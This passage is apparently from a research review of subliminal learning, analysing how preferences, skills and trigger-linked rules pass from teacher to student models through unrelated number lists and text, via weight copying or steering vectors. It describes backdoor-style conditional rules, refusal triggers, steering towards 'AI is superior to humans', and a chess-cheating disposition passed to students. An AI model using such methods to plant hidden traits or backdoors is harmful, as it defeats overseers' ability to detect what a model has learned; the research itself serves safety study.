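Three public versions of Pythia meant for this kind of comparison were supposed to have different random initializations. But at the first training step, their weights were identical to the original model's, so in effect they shared its initialization. Tang and colleagues discovered this by comparing early checkpoints, and trained new versions for the comparison.

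Numbers from teachers based on Pythia's checkpoint at step 85,000 had more effect on later checkpoints from the same pre-training run than on that one. This is some evidence against a simple copy account, because if students mainly copied deltas, we might expect a teacher's numbers to have the most effect on the checkpoint the teacher started from.

Two factors multiplied together explained most of the variation in transfer between teacher-student pairs: how well the teacher's checkpoint passes on a preference and how well the student's checkpoint acquires it. In one comparison of eight checkpoints, this product explained 95% of the variation without accounting for how close the checkpoints were. However, all eight came from the later part of one training run, so closeness may still matter for models with separate histories.

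### How little the number lists need to contain

The copy account also depends on how much information about the delta reaches the student. Tang and colleagues tried removing almost everything from the teacher's lists except the number frequencies. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's 10,000 lists, then took lists from the untuned model and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The new numbers did not depend on the prompt or on one another.

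Across four animals and three Pythia models, training on these artificial lists preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer. In one model, when the teacher preferred dogs, students named dogs with a probability of 0.730 after training on the teacher's lists, 0.459 after training on the artificial ones, and 0.011 in the control. Transfer also depended on which numbers were common. It nearly disappeared in five of six comparisons when the researchers kept the shape of the distribution but reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits.

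These percentages may overstate how much the frequencies explain. The teachers usually wrote one number per list, while the artificial lists contained about ten, so students trained on the artificial lists received many more samples from the distribution. When the artificial lists were cut to one number each, the dog preference kept only 29% of its transfer in the finished Pythia-160M model. In OLMo, the longer artificial lists preserved 5% to 36% of the transfer of an elephant preference. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers across lists removed most of the effect, so order and context probably matter more in those models.

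The numbers ran from 0 to 999, so at most 999 independent values describe their frequencies. The artificial lists depended on the teacher only through those values. Two teachers with the same frequencies would therefore produce equivalent training data, even if only one of them had learned where Ilse Tarnow was born. This means that at most 999 values can convey much of a preference, though they are far too few to convey most of a delta with millions of independent entries.

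This doesn't rule out a small amount of copying. Numbers have no obvious connection with dogs, so the student's weights must link the two, and in a student that shares the teacher's base, that link could run through some of the weights that changed in the teacher. Even then, the student would need to copy only a few directions of the teacher's delta to acquire the preference, so the transfer of a preference is weak evidence that the student copied anything else.

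### Distillation can include the trait's own tokens

The difference between pairs of models with and without a shared base nearly vanished when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation. The students wrote continuations of ordinary web text and other documents, and the teacher supplied probabilities for the full vocabulary at each position. Pythia-160M pairs with a shared base had no consistent advantage over pairs without one. In a set of 30 pairs of different models, which included larger models and other families, a preference for bears also passed from teacher to student in 26. In 13 of the 30, it passed more strongly than it did from a teacher with the student's own base.

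This evidence that a shared base makes little difference is weaker than it first appears. The researchers removed text that mentioned the animal, but the student was still trained on the teacher's probability for the token "bear" at every position. Learning to raise that probability is close to learning the preference directly, and it doesn't require the two models to have similar weights.

To test this, the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation. When the teacher and student shared a base, transfer fell sharply but remained above the control. Almost no transfer survived from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. A few related words may have remained, so the surviving transfer might not have been entirely subliminal. These results suggest that much of the transfer between different bases came from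 the animal tokens, while a shared base helped the preference pass through other tokens.

### Adding noise to both models

Another way to study the role of the base is to disturb its weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding Gaussian noise to the weights of the teacher and student made subliminal transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama. The paper presents this as evidence that weight structures unrelated to meaning are crucial to the transfer.

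The implications for the copy account depend on whether the teacher and student received the same noise. If they did, the result is compatible with copying, because they still shared a base and the noise could have strengthened transfer by creating the same arbitrary links between numbers and traits in both models. If they received different noise, they no longer started from exactly the same weights, and the stronger transfer would be hard to explain with a simple version of the copy account.

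### Copying weights or matching outputs?

These findings have two plausible interpretations. Students that share their teacher's base may copy part of its delta, while transfer between different bases happens by other routes, such as direct training on animal tokens. Alternatively, transfer may generally happen because the student learns to match the teacher's outputs, and a shared base only makes it easier for that match to extend from numbers to animals.

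The first interpretation explains why a shared base helps so much when students see only sampled numbers. It also fits the findings that transfer between Pythia models of different sizes disappeared once the animal tokens were gone, and that letter-counting did not pass between model families. The second interpretation fits the digit networks with new hidden layers, and it would make the low parameter cosines unsurprising.

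The two interpretations overlap because, in the linear theory, matching the teacher's outputs from a shared base produces a partial copy of the teacher's delta. They differ mainly on whether that copy is necessary for the trait to pass to the student, or is just one way that matching the teacher on numbers can affect the student's answers about animals.

The second interpretation seems better, but "only makes it easier" understates the role of the base. Many functions match the teacher's on number lists but differ from it on animals. For the student to move towards the teacher's function, its weights must connect numbers and animals roughly as the teacher's do. A shared base ensures this at the start of training, while separate pre-training on similar text seems to produce it only weakly and unreliably.

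Merging has a stricter requirement than distillation because it combines weights by position and has no later step to correct a mismatch. Distillation can adjust the student's weights, however they are arranged, until the student's outputs match the teacher's.

Merging and subliminal learning also differ when models share random starting weights but no pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that adding the weight changes of eight such models gave almost no improvement over an untrained network, yet subliminal learning works well between digit networks that share only their random starting weights. A student could therefore pick up a teacher's trait even if their weight changes would merge badly.

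A more direct test of copying would use a fine-tuned teacher and a student that shares its base and learned the teacher's trait from number lists. Researchers could split the student's delta into the part along the teacher's delta and the part at right angles to it, then add each part to the base separately. If the first part produced most of the trait and the same part of a control student's delta did not, copying would be a good explanation. If the trait came mainly from the second part, the student would have acquired it largely through weight changes different from the teacher's.

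## Is what passes a single direction in the model's activations?

A prompted teacher has the same weights as the base model, so in the standard number-sequence experiment the copy account's formula becomes

δ_student = c·0 + remainder

and everything that makes the student favour owls has to be in the remainder. This is a serious problem for the copy account, because much of the evidence for subliminal learning comes from prompted teachers.

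A prompt still changes the teacher's activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that this change is close to a single steering vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations by nearly the same vector without the prompt. If so, the student copies the prompt's effect on activations and can produce it with weight changes of its own.

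### A prompt as a steering vector

Let h(p + x) be a model's activations at some layer when it reads the system prompt p followed by a request for numbers x. The teacher vector is the average change that the trait prompt makes in the base model:

v_teacher = average over x of [h_base(trait prompt + x) − h_base(neutral prompt + x)]

The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes when both models read the neutral prompt:

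v_student = average over x of [h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h_base(neutral prompt + x)]

The cosine between the student's change in activations and the teacher vector rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine stayed at about 0.1.

A vector can line up with the teacher's without causing the trait, so the researchers also added and removed each vector. They did this with prompted teachers and with a Qwen teacher they had fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers expressing a love of cats.

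| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the base model with v_teacher, then train a student on its numbers | Student's preference rises well above the base model's | Student acquires about 50% of the usual preference |
| Remove v_teacher while the teacher writes numbers | Almost no transfer | No transfer |
| Add v_student to the untrained base model | Preference rises well above the base model's | Base model shows 58% of the student's preference |
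| Remove v_student from the trained student | Over half of the preference disappears | Over 80% of the preference disappears |

These are good tests because they intervene on both the teacher and the student, but the layer and strength varied from test to test. To steer the prompted Qwen teacher, the researchers added the vector at three times its measured size, and for the fine-tuned teacher, five times. So the tests show that enough of this direction can produce the trait, but not that the prompt does nothing else.

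Another measurement suggests that the prompt does much more than add the teacher vector at one position. It scored how well the unprompted base model predicted the cat teacher's numbers. Adding the teacher vector at the marker that opens the model's reply closed about 32% of the gap between having no prompt and having the cat prompt. That is a large share for one vector, but the rest of the effect must come from other positions, other directions or changes that vary with the text.

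### Why some traits pass and others do not

If the steering account is right and students acquire the teacher vector, a trait should pass only when adding that vector to the base model produces the trait. Steering Qwen with the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made it name those animals, and its students did not acquire those preferences. Across the 16 animals tested, the correlation between steering and transfer was about 0.75. Steering worked for peacocks, but the student had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, the student named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

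Students also learn random vectors. In another experiment, the researchers added a random vector to the base model's activations while it wrote numbers. Students trained on these numbers moved along the vector and became better at predicting the steered model's text, but they acquired no recognisable trait. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang gave a similar result, because steering with them rarely produced the style in the first place. A student can therefore acquire a direction without showing a visible trait, and testing only for the trait can miss this.

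This would also explain why a shared base helps. Within one model, the cat direction affects both the choice of numbers and the choice of animals. Another model represents cats along a different direction that affects its numbers differently. After training on a Qwen2.5-7B teacher's numbers, students with the same base named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training. For students of four other sizes in the Qwen2.5 family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

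### What remains of the copy account

A weaker version of the copy account remains possible. Adding v to a layer's activations has the same effect as adding v to that layer's biases, the constants a network adds to its activations. A teacher steered at one layer is therefore equivalent to a fine-tuned teacher whose delta is v in those biases and zero everywhere else. If the student could train the same biases, the one-step argument would apply, and the student's first step would have a non-negative inner product with v.

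A LoRA student usually trains only weight matrices, so it has to produce v some other way. Suppose the inputs to a weight matrix have a common part m, so that each input is x = m + u and u averages to zero. The rank-1 change

ΔW = v mᵀ/|m|²

adds this to the matrix's output:

ΔW x = v(1 + m·u/|m|²)

Its average is exactly v, so the student can reproduce the steering vector with a very simple weight change, even though the teacher's weights never changed. The parameter cosine is undefined in this case because the teacher's weight delta is zero.

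The fine-tuned teacher tests the original copy account more directly, since it had a delta that the student could have copied. Removing one direction from its activations still prevented transfer. Its students named cats 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data, less often than the prompted teacher's students. However, this teacher had learned little more than a preference for cats, so most of its delta's effect may well have been close to a constant vector. A teacher that had learned hundreds of unrelated facts may have no single direction to remove.

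The steering account also fails for the digit experiment. When the researchers froze the student's weight matrices and trained only its biases on the auxiliary outputs, its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. To classify digits, the student's hidden layers have to respond differently to different images, and biases can't do that alone because they add the same constants for every image.

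### Teachers steered towards whole phrases

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, replaced the prompt with a vector they trained to make the teacher produce a chosen answer. They added the vector at every token position and in almost every layer while the teacher wrote lists of random numbers, then trained students on 10,000 of those lists. The answers included nine animals and eight short statements, such as "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple".

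Steering passed on animal preferences more strongly than prompting did in all four models tested. Prompting had a clear effect only in Qwen. For the statements, steering also raised the probability that students gave to the words, but the probability stayed low.

The researchers then examined where the student's activations had changed. When they steered a later group of layers in the teacher, the strongest alignment in the student also moved to later layers. Subtracting the vector from the teacher's activations generally moved the student in the opposite direction. This is better evidence of copying than similar behaviour alone, because a student could in principle match the teacher's numbers by changing quite different layers.

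Morgulis and Hewitt also froze the base model and trained only a single vector on the steered teacher's numbers. This vector had a high cosine similarity with the one used to steer the teacher. When they added it to the model's activations, the model could answer neutral questions such as "Who are you?" by repeating the hidden statement, as it did with the one about Obama. So number lists can contain enough information to identify a direction that represents a whole sentence.

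A model that says "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple" when asked who it is has acquired a tendency to produce that sentence, but this doesn't show that a fact was transferred. As with Ilse Tarnow's birthplace, showing that the model had learned the claim would take more specific questions, such as who runs Apple and who runs other companies.

The recovery method also failed with prompted teachers. It assumes that the teacher adds the same vector across a run of consecutive layers, but a prompt probably has different effects in different layers. Steered teachers are useful for tracing a signal, but the signal in their numbers may be simpler and stronger than the signal in a prompted teacher's numbers.

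### How much of the direction does the student acquire?

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. They prompted teachers to love particular animals or colours and trained each student on 100,000 number lists. The student's average change in activations had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the change caused by its teacher's prompt, and the student moved 26% of the way along the teacher's direction.

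These figures are related in the same way as the parameter cosine and c:

0.26 = 0.63 × |v_student| / |v_teacher|

The student's vector was therefore about 0.4 times as long as the teacher's. This fits a partial, noisy copy much better than the weight comparisons did, though those came from a different kind of distillation.

However, much of the match between student and teacher is not specific to the trait. The six teachers' directions had cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 with one another, presumably because the prompts all described an intense love of something. When Amjith and colleagues subtracted the average direction for each category (animals or colours), the cosine between student and teacher fell to 0.31. The cosine with the other teachers in the same category was −0.15, so every student's direction still had a component specific to its own teacher.

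Training on numbers also changed how the students represented images. Their activations for unrelated pictures moved towards those for pictures of the teacher's favourite animal or colour. Adding the student's average change in text activations to the base model produced the same kind of shift, at 211% of the size of the student's.

The students acquired the subject of the teacher's prompt more reliably than the attitude towards it. Students whose teacher was prompted to love cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students whose teacher was prompted to hate cats did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did matter for owls and the colour crimson, which students rarely named as favourites when their teacher was prompted to hate them. A vector that steers a model towards the topic of cats is evidently easier to pass on than the more specific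 information that the model hates cats.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that training can strengthen a different trait in the student more than the teacher's own. They prompted teachers with 30 traits in each category, such as colours or cities, and measured how training changed the student's log-probability for every trait in the category. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. When the teacher was prompted to love vermilion, the student's log-probability for "red" rose by 10.89 relative to a control, while that for "vermilion" rose by only 0.16.

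This is roughly what we would expect if students acquire a direction, since similar colours tend to have similar directions. Zhao and Zhong tested the idea by adding a scaled-down version of each prompt's vector to the base model. The resulting changes in its answers correlated with the changes in the students at 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. But these are only correlations, and the similarity between two teachers' number distributions also predicted transfer, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. Adding the vector predicted transfer better in every setting, which slightly favours the steering account.

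### The direction depends on context

A steering vector is constant, but the weight change that produces it in the student need not act in every context. Nief and colleagues showed this by changing the system prompt. They trained students to prefer wolves, using either Qwen's default system prompt or one that called the model ChatGPT. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves at different LoRA ranks, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

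| Prompt in training → prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| ChatGPT → ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT → Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

A student that nearly always named wolves under one prompt almost never did so under the other. The best rank also changed with the prompt. With the Qwen prompt, it was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Researchers could therefore miss a trait if they tested a student with the wrong system prompt.

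The researchers next switched the LoRA adapters on and off at individual tokens. Leaving them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the preference, and leaving them on everywhere except at that word removed it. The MLP layers in the first half of the network contributed most. An unmodified model with the ChatGPT prompt also acquired the preference when the researchers copied those layers' outputs into it, even at other tokens.

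So the effect is an activation signal that works in other contexts, but the student's weights produce it only in a familiar one. The same kind of rank-1 change can do this. If k is the activation at the word "Qwen", the change

ΔW = v kᵀ/|k|²

adds v at that word and almost nothing at tokens whose activations are nearly at right angles to k. This also explains how the steering tests could find such a consistent vector, since they measured students with a neutral system prompt in a familiar format.

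Nief and colleagues found something close to this structure in the adapters. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of size:

BA = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

Here w₁ determines which inputs the first piece responds to, and u₁ is the direction it adds to the output. At ranks below 64, keeping only the first piece of each adapter preserved most of the preference. Every adapted matrix has its own first piece, and the later pieces were not much smaller than the first, so the whole delta does not reduce to one direction. The preference seems to occupy a small part of the delta, and the rest may mostly help the student predict numbers.

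### Does transfer need LoRA or an adaptive optimiser?

If subliminal learning needed LoRA, it would matter much less to developers who update all of a model's weights. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports the same for prompted teachers in three models. Both studies normally used 10,000 number lists.

But transfer does occur with more data, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment with 500,000 lists, or with a stronger signal. Amjith and colleagues fully fine-tuned two cat students on 100,000 lists and used them as the text encoder of an image generator, the part that reads the prompt. Given the prompt "My favorite animal", the generator drew cats 21.4 percentage points more often than with the original encoder. With LoRA students, the increase was 9.9 points. Morgulis and Hewitt saw transfer with only 10,000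 lists, but their teachers were steered. The steering-vector researchers also found that fully fine-tuned students acquired traits from steered teachers, though less strongly than LoRA students did.

These results suggest that LoRA makes a weak signal easier to acquire. LoRA gives a student fewer ways to fit the number lists, so the student may be more likely to use a direction that also affects its animal preferences. A student that can change all its weights may fit the numbers without changing those preferences.

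It is less clear whether transfer requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks this scaling, did not pass on a preference for cats, even with a learning rate high enough to match Adam's final training loss. Morgulis and Hewitt did get transfer with SGD from steered teachers, using a learning rate for Qwen 1,500 times the one they used for Adam. They also say that Nief and colleagues succeeded with SGD, but the steering-vector researchers could not replicate that result. Tang and colleagues' results with small Pythia models are further evidence that adaptive optimisers aren't strictly necessary.

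Adam seems to help mainly by keeping a few weights from dominating training, which other methods can also do. The steering-vector researchers found that a small share of LoRA weights had very large gradients, which dominated training under SGD. When they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and used one common scale for the rest, which is very close to running plain SGD on them, the preference passed.

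### What could one direction carry?

A steering vector for Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter on all its main matrices has about 20 million. Even the vector could have room for a few facts, but using it to convey them is difficult because it is the same whatever the question.

Suppose a model's logit for a city is u_city·h, where h is its activations at the last layer. Adding v to h changes the difference between the logits for Riga and Oslo by

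(u_Riga − u_Oslo)·v

for every question. Ilse Tarnow was born in Riga. If another invented person was born in Oslo and the base model has no preference between the cities for either person, no choice of v can give both right answers.

When the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers process it together with the question, so its effect can vary with the question. A model steered towards cats can therefore name them as its favourite animal without also naming them as its least favourite. But this relies on connections the base model already has, and it has none between Tarnow and Riga.

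Colours illustrate this limit. Amjith and colleagues took the change in activations caused by the word "crimson" in "A crimson dress" and added it to the prompt "A dress". The image generator drew a crimson dress when they added the change at the word "dress", but mostly did not when they spread it evenly over the prompt. Spreading a change evenly was enough to turn an unspecified creature into a cat or an owl. A property of one object has to be attached to that object, whereas a general leaning does not. Skills pose a similar problem because the right answer depends on the input, and steering vectors reproduce some skills poorly.

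A whole delta can make these distinctions. For the two invented people, it could contain

ΔW = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

where k₁ matches the activations for Tarnow's name and k₂ those for the other person's. The first term then pushes towards Riga only when the text mentions Tarnow, and the second towards Oslo only when it mentions the other person.

The same selectivity would make the facts hard to pass on through numbers. If x is an activation while the teacher writes a number list, Tarnow's entry changes the output by v₁(k₁·x). When x is nearly at right angles to k₁, the numbers contain almost no trace of the fact. The student's training is also selective. Under plain gradient descent, each token changes a weight matrix by a multiple of g xᵀ, where x is now the matrix's input at that token and g is the gradient at its output. Training on number lists therefore mostly changes the student's responses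 to inputs that occur in number lists. "Qwen" is in the system prompt during both training and testing, so the student can learn to associate a preference with it. Tarnow's name never occurs in the training data, so her birthplace could pass to the student only if the model's activations for her name overlapped with those for the numbers or the surrounding prompt.

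## Have new skills passed through unrelated data?

A constant shift in a student's activations can pass on a preference but is less suited to passing on a skill. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills can still be passed on, using fine-tuned teachers and training text unrelated to the skill.

If a student scores higher after such training, it may have become better at using an ability its base already had, or it may have acquired information the base lacked, which is much closer to learning a fact. The two are hard to tell apart for ordinary skills, because the base's pre-training usually included something similar. The researchers therefore invented a task that pre-training could not have covered, which was to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights.

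### Predicting a random network

The network takes four whole numbers from −50 to 50 and returns four others. It has two hidden layers of 16 units each and 420 weights in total. For example, the correct outputs for −4, −16, −3 and 25 are 5, 6, −3 and 3. The rule is arbitrary, so a model can learn it only from examples or from another model that has already learned it.

Dubiński and colleagues scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in the right answers that the predictions explain:

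R² = 1 − Σ(prediction − answer)² / Σ(answer − average answer)²

They averaged this over the four outputs. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0. A linear formula fitted to the teacher's training examples scored 0.27, so a model that scores higher must have learned something about the network's non-linear behaviour.

The teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained on 50,000 examples, going through the set five times. It then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of general requests. The researchers discarded any text that contained digits or any word from the task prompt. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trained to match the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens. The researchers had also removed digits, number words and words such as "minus" from those tokens.

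| Predictor | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average answer | 0.00 | 5.46 |
| Linear formula | 0.27 | 4.48 |
| Student trained on sampled tokens | 0.00 | 5.88 |
| Student trained on teacher probabilities | 0.38 | 3.73 |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 1.05 |

The student that matched the teacher's probabilities had clearly learned something about the random network. Words can carry this information because fine-tuning on the number task also very slightly changes the probabilities the teacher assigns to words. The data is also large enough to hold it, since 260,000 texts with up to 32 probabilities per token contain far more than 420 numbers.

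An R² of 0.38 does not mean that the student had 38% of the skill. If every answer lay 21% of the way from the average to the right one, the errors would be 79% as large as those from always giving the average, and R² would be

1 − 0.79² ≈ 0.38

The student's average error was 68% as large, which suggests its answers were often closer than in this example but sometimes far off.

The student trained on sampled tokens learned only how to format its answers. All its answers consisted of four whole numbers, compared with 3 of the base model's 3,000, but the numbers were no better than the average. The base model could already produce this format when a system prompt described it, so the sampled text passed on a disposition to use the format and not the new skill. Sampling makes the signal much noisier, which probably explains at least part of the failure.

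The researchers repeated the experiment with two other random networks and got weaker results. The table gives R² for each, with the main network last.

| Network | Linear formula | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 (main result) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

On average, the students scored 0.28 and the linear formulas 0.27, so the evidence that non-linear behaviour passed comes mostly from one network, although each of the other two students beat the linear formula on at least one of the four outputs. The evidence that some new information passed is much stronger, because a student that had learned nothing about its network should score about 0 or worse, and all three scored well above that.

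### Strengthening an existing skill

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could already count letters, though badly. When asked how often a letter occurred in a list of 11 to 13 words, it was right 27.3% of the time. Each count from 0 to 10 was the correct answer equally often, so guessing would score about 9%.

After learning to count letters, the teacher answered 11,000 Alpaca instructions, none of which involved letter counting or spelling. Students trained on these answers, without the teacher's probabilities, scored 44.1% on average. Control students trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. In a second version with a different training setup, the teacher scored 95.2% and its students 59.8%.

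These gains are larger and easier to interpret than those on the random network, and they didn't require teacher probabilities. But they show an existing skill getting stronger. A student could improve this much by relying more on a counting method the base model already had. The teacher's text would then only have to convey a general tendency to use that method.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for mathematics in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They fine-tuned a teacher on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and trained students only on number lists the teacher generated. The students' scores rose on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, while control students' scores changed much less. Dong and colleagues describe what passed to the students as a general problem-solving tendency. That seems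 right, because their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could already solve many such problems, so students might improve just by working more carefully.

### A student from another model family

Dubiński and colleagues also used the Qwen teacher's answers to train a student based on Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, a model from a different developer. The student scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. The model was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

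The researchers reasonably see this as consistent with Cloud and colleagues' finding that subliminal learning requires a shared base. But all three Nemotron scores are close to chance. If the Qwen students mostly strengthened a skill they already had, Nemotron may have failed because it had so little of that skill to strengthen. A better comparison would use a student from another family that could already count letters about as well as Qwen.

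Dispositions can also sometimes pass between model families. Tang and colleagues found that preferences for animals, trees and colours passed between some separately trained models. Dong and colleagues prompted a Qwen teacher to identify as GPT, removed all model names from its data, and trained a Gemma student on the result. The student came to rank GPT first among possible identities. The comparison was with a student of an unprompted Qwen teacher, so the effect didn't come only from training on another model's output. But an identity, like a favourite animal, is a choice among names the student already knows, so these results don't show that a skill could pass in the same way.

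### A rule that links a cue to a response

A conditional rule is a little more like a fact, because it pairs a cue with a response. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names they had trained on, and never for prompts with male names or no names.

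Each student trained on about 90,000 number lists to match its teacher's probabilities for the tokens that can occur in such lists. The students answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with the same female names, an average of 23.5%, and on an average of 0.0% of the other prompts. The lists were not a random sample of the teachers' output, so a random sample of the same size might have passed on less of this behavior.

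The log of the ratio between the probability of a French answer and that of an English one was 42.1 higher for female names than for male names in the teachers, and 12.0 higher in the students. By this measure, the students had about 29% of the teachers' effect, but they showed it only in the prompts where it was enough to make the model start in French. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a weak copy produces an answer only after crossing a threshold.

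The students answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that their teachers had not trained on, and on 17.3% of prompts with a new wording. They had evidently linked French to female names in general, a category the base model already recognised. To learn Ilse Tarnow's birthplace, a student would have to link it to one particular name.

Another student learned the rule from sampled tokens, but it took 4.5 million number lists. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. The share of its answers in French reached 17.0% and ended at 8.5%, though this was a single run, so the final decline may not mean much. Results also varied greatly with the training setup, and under some settings students answered in French at most 1.0% of the time.

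In a separate experiment on dispositions, a teacher steered to cheat at chess generated number lists. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested a different conditional rule by fine-tuning Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse requests containing a trigger, such as a nonsense word or a particular number. The teachers refused nearly all of these requests. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text refused 1.72% of them, compared with 2.19% for the base models. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.47%.

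These results support the finding that conditional rules pass much more easily through probabilities. However, the 20.47% combines two kinds of training data. Students trained on number lists averaged 9.9%, and students trained on answers to general questions averaged 31.0%. With general questions, the teacher's probabilities can include the words of a refusal, so the student may be learning the response directly. The number lists are closer to the French experiment, and on them students with the teacher's base averaged 12.8% and smaller models from the same family averaged 7.0%.

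The failure with sampled text does not conflict with the French result, because Mansurov and colleagues trained each student on 3,000 texts, three times over, while the French student needed hundreds of times as many training examples to show any effect. They also ran most settings only once, so small differences between them are unreliable.

### Can a prompt or a steering vector do the same?

If a short system prompt could produce these skills in the base model, passing them on would be no more surprising than passing on a preference for owls. Dubiński and colleagues tried several such prompts. The best one for letter counting, an instruction to scan the text silently and keep a running tally, raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 29.8%. Prompts with warnings against undercounting did no better, so the students' gains probably don't come from correcting a simple habit of answering too low.

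For the random network, prompts that described the task or the network's structure gave far larger errors than always answering with the average. Including 128 worked examples reduced the average error to 5.59, still slightly worse than the 5.46 from always giving the average. The examples contained useful information, since a linear formula fitted to 128 of them would probably score an R² of about 0.24, but the model couldn't use them well. The test therefore shows that the base lacked the skill, but it is weaker evidence of how complex the skill is.

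Steering vectors were much more effective. The researchers froze the base model and optimised one vector on labelled examples of each task, which they added to a single layer at the last token of the prompt. For the random network, the vector scored 0.39, about the same as the student.

That is surprising because the vector is the same for every input, although later layers can combine it with the numbers in the prompt. The vector also has 2,048 entries, more than the network's 420 weights, so it could hold a lot of information about them. This makes it harder to distinguish strengthening a skill from acquiring a new one, because the base lacked the information but already had much of the machinery needed to use it.

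However, the vector's skill was less robust than the student's. In one test, the researchers added 0.5 to every input, giving values between the whole numbers used in training. In another, they wrote the original inputs as English words. The table gives R² for each test.

| Predictor | Ordinary inputs | Shifted by 0.5 | Written as words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
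| Student | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

On the shifted inputs, the student and the teacher each kept 76% of their original R², while the vector kept 28%. Whatever the student acquired seems to work more like the teacher's skill than the vector does.

The results for letter counting are less clear. A steering vector scored 48.8%, between one group of students at 44.1% and another at 59.8%. On texts with 11 to 15 occurrences of the letter, more than in any training example, the higher-scoring group got 11.1% and the vector 0.0%. But if those five counts were equally common, always answering "12" would score 20%. These students had at least learned to give higher answers than any the teacher had trained on, but not necessarily to count accurately.

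These comparisons count against the view that subliminal learning always passes on one constant direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that students did not acquire the effects of system prompts that a steering vector could not approximate well. In Dubiński and colleagues' study, students acquired skills that one vector reproduced only in part. But the teachers differed, since Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for these tasks. They also optimised a new vector for each task instead of measuring the student's own average change in activations and testing the student with that change removed. A vector optimised on whole numbers may depend on details of those inputs, and vectors at several layers might have reproduced more of the skills.

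A single direction can also produce a conditional skill or rule. In the sampled-token version of the French experiment, the teacher was the base model with one steering vector added, the same for every prompt. The teacher still used French only for female names, because the base model already distinguished them from male ones. A student could therefore learn this rule by acquiring one direction, while learning the random network seems to require more.

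### Did the students copy the teacher's weight change?

Dubiński and colleagues present their work as an existence proof and use deliberately artificial tasks. Amjith and colleagues have since cited the random-network and backdoor results as evidence that capabilities can pass, but did not repeat the experiments. Dubiński and colleagues also did not compare the students' deltas with those of their teachers, which is a bigger gap for the copy account.

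We would expect the random-network result if the student had acquired a partial copy. The student shared its teacher's base, it learned an arbitrary function that its training text never mentioned, and its R² fell by the same proportion as the teacher's on shifted inputs. But in the distillation experiments by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, students behaved much like their teachers even though their deltas were nearly at right angles to the teachers', and the same could have happened here. The matching fall in R² could also be typical of any model that has partly learned the task. To check, a researcher could train a copy of the base directly on the task until it scored 0.38, then test it on shifted inputs too.

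The three random networks would also make a good test of copying. Their teachers shared a base and a question format and differed mainly in the function they had learned, so the students could serve as controls for one another. As in the test proposed earlier, a researcher could add to the base model only the part of a student's delta that lies along its teacher's delta. If the resulting model predicted the right network's outputs much better than a model built the same way from another student's delta, the student would have copied weight changes that hold some of the new skill.

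## Can facts pass from teacher to student in the same way?

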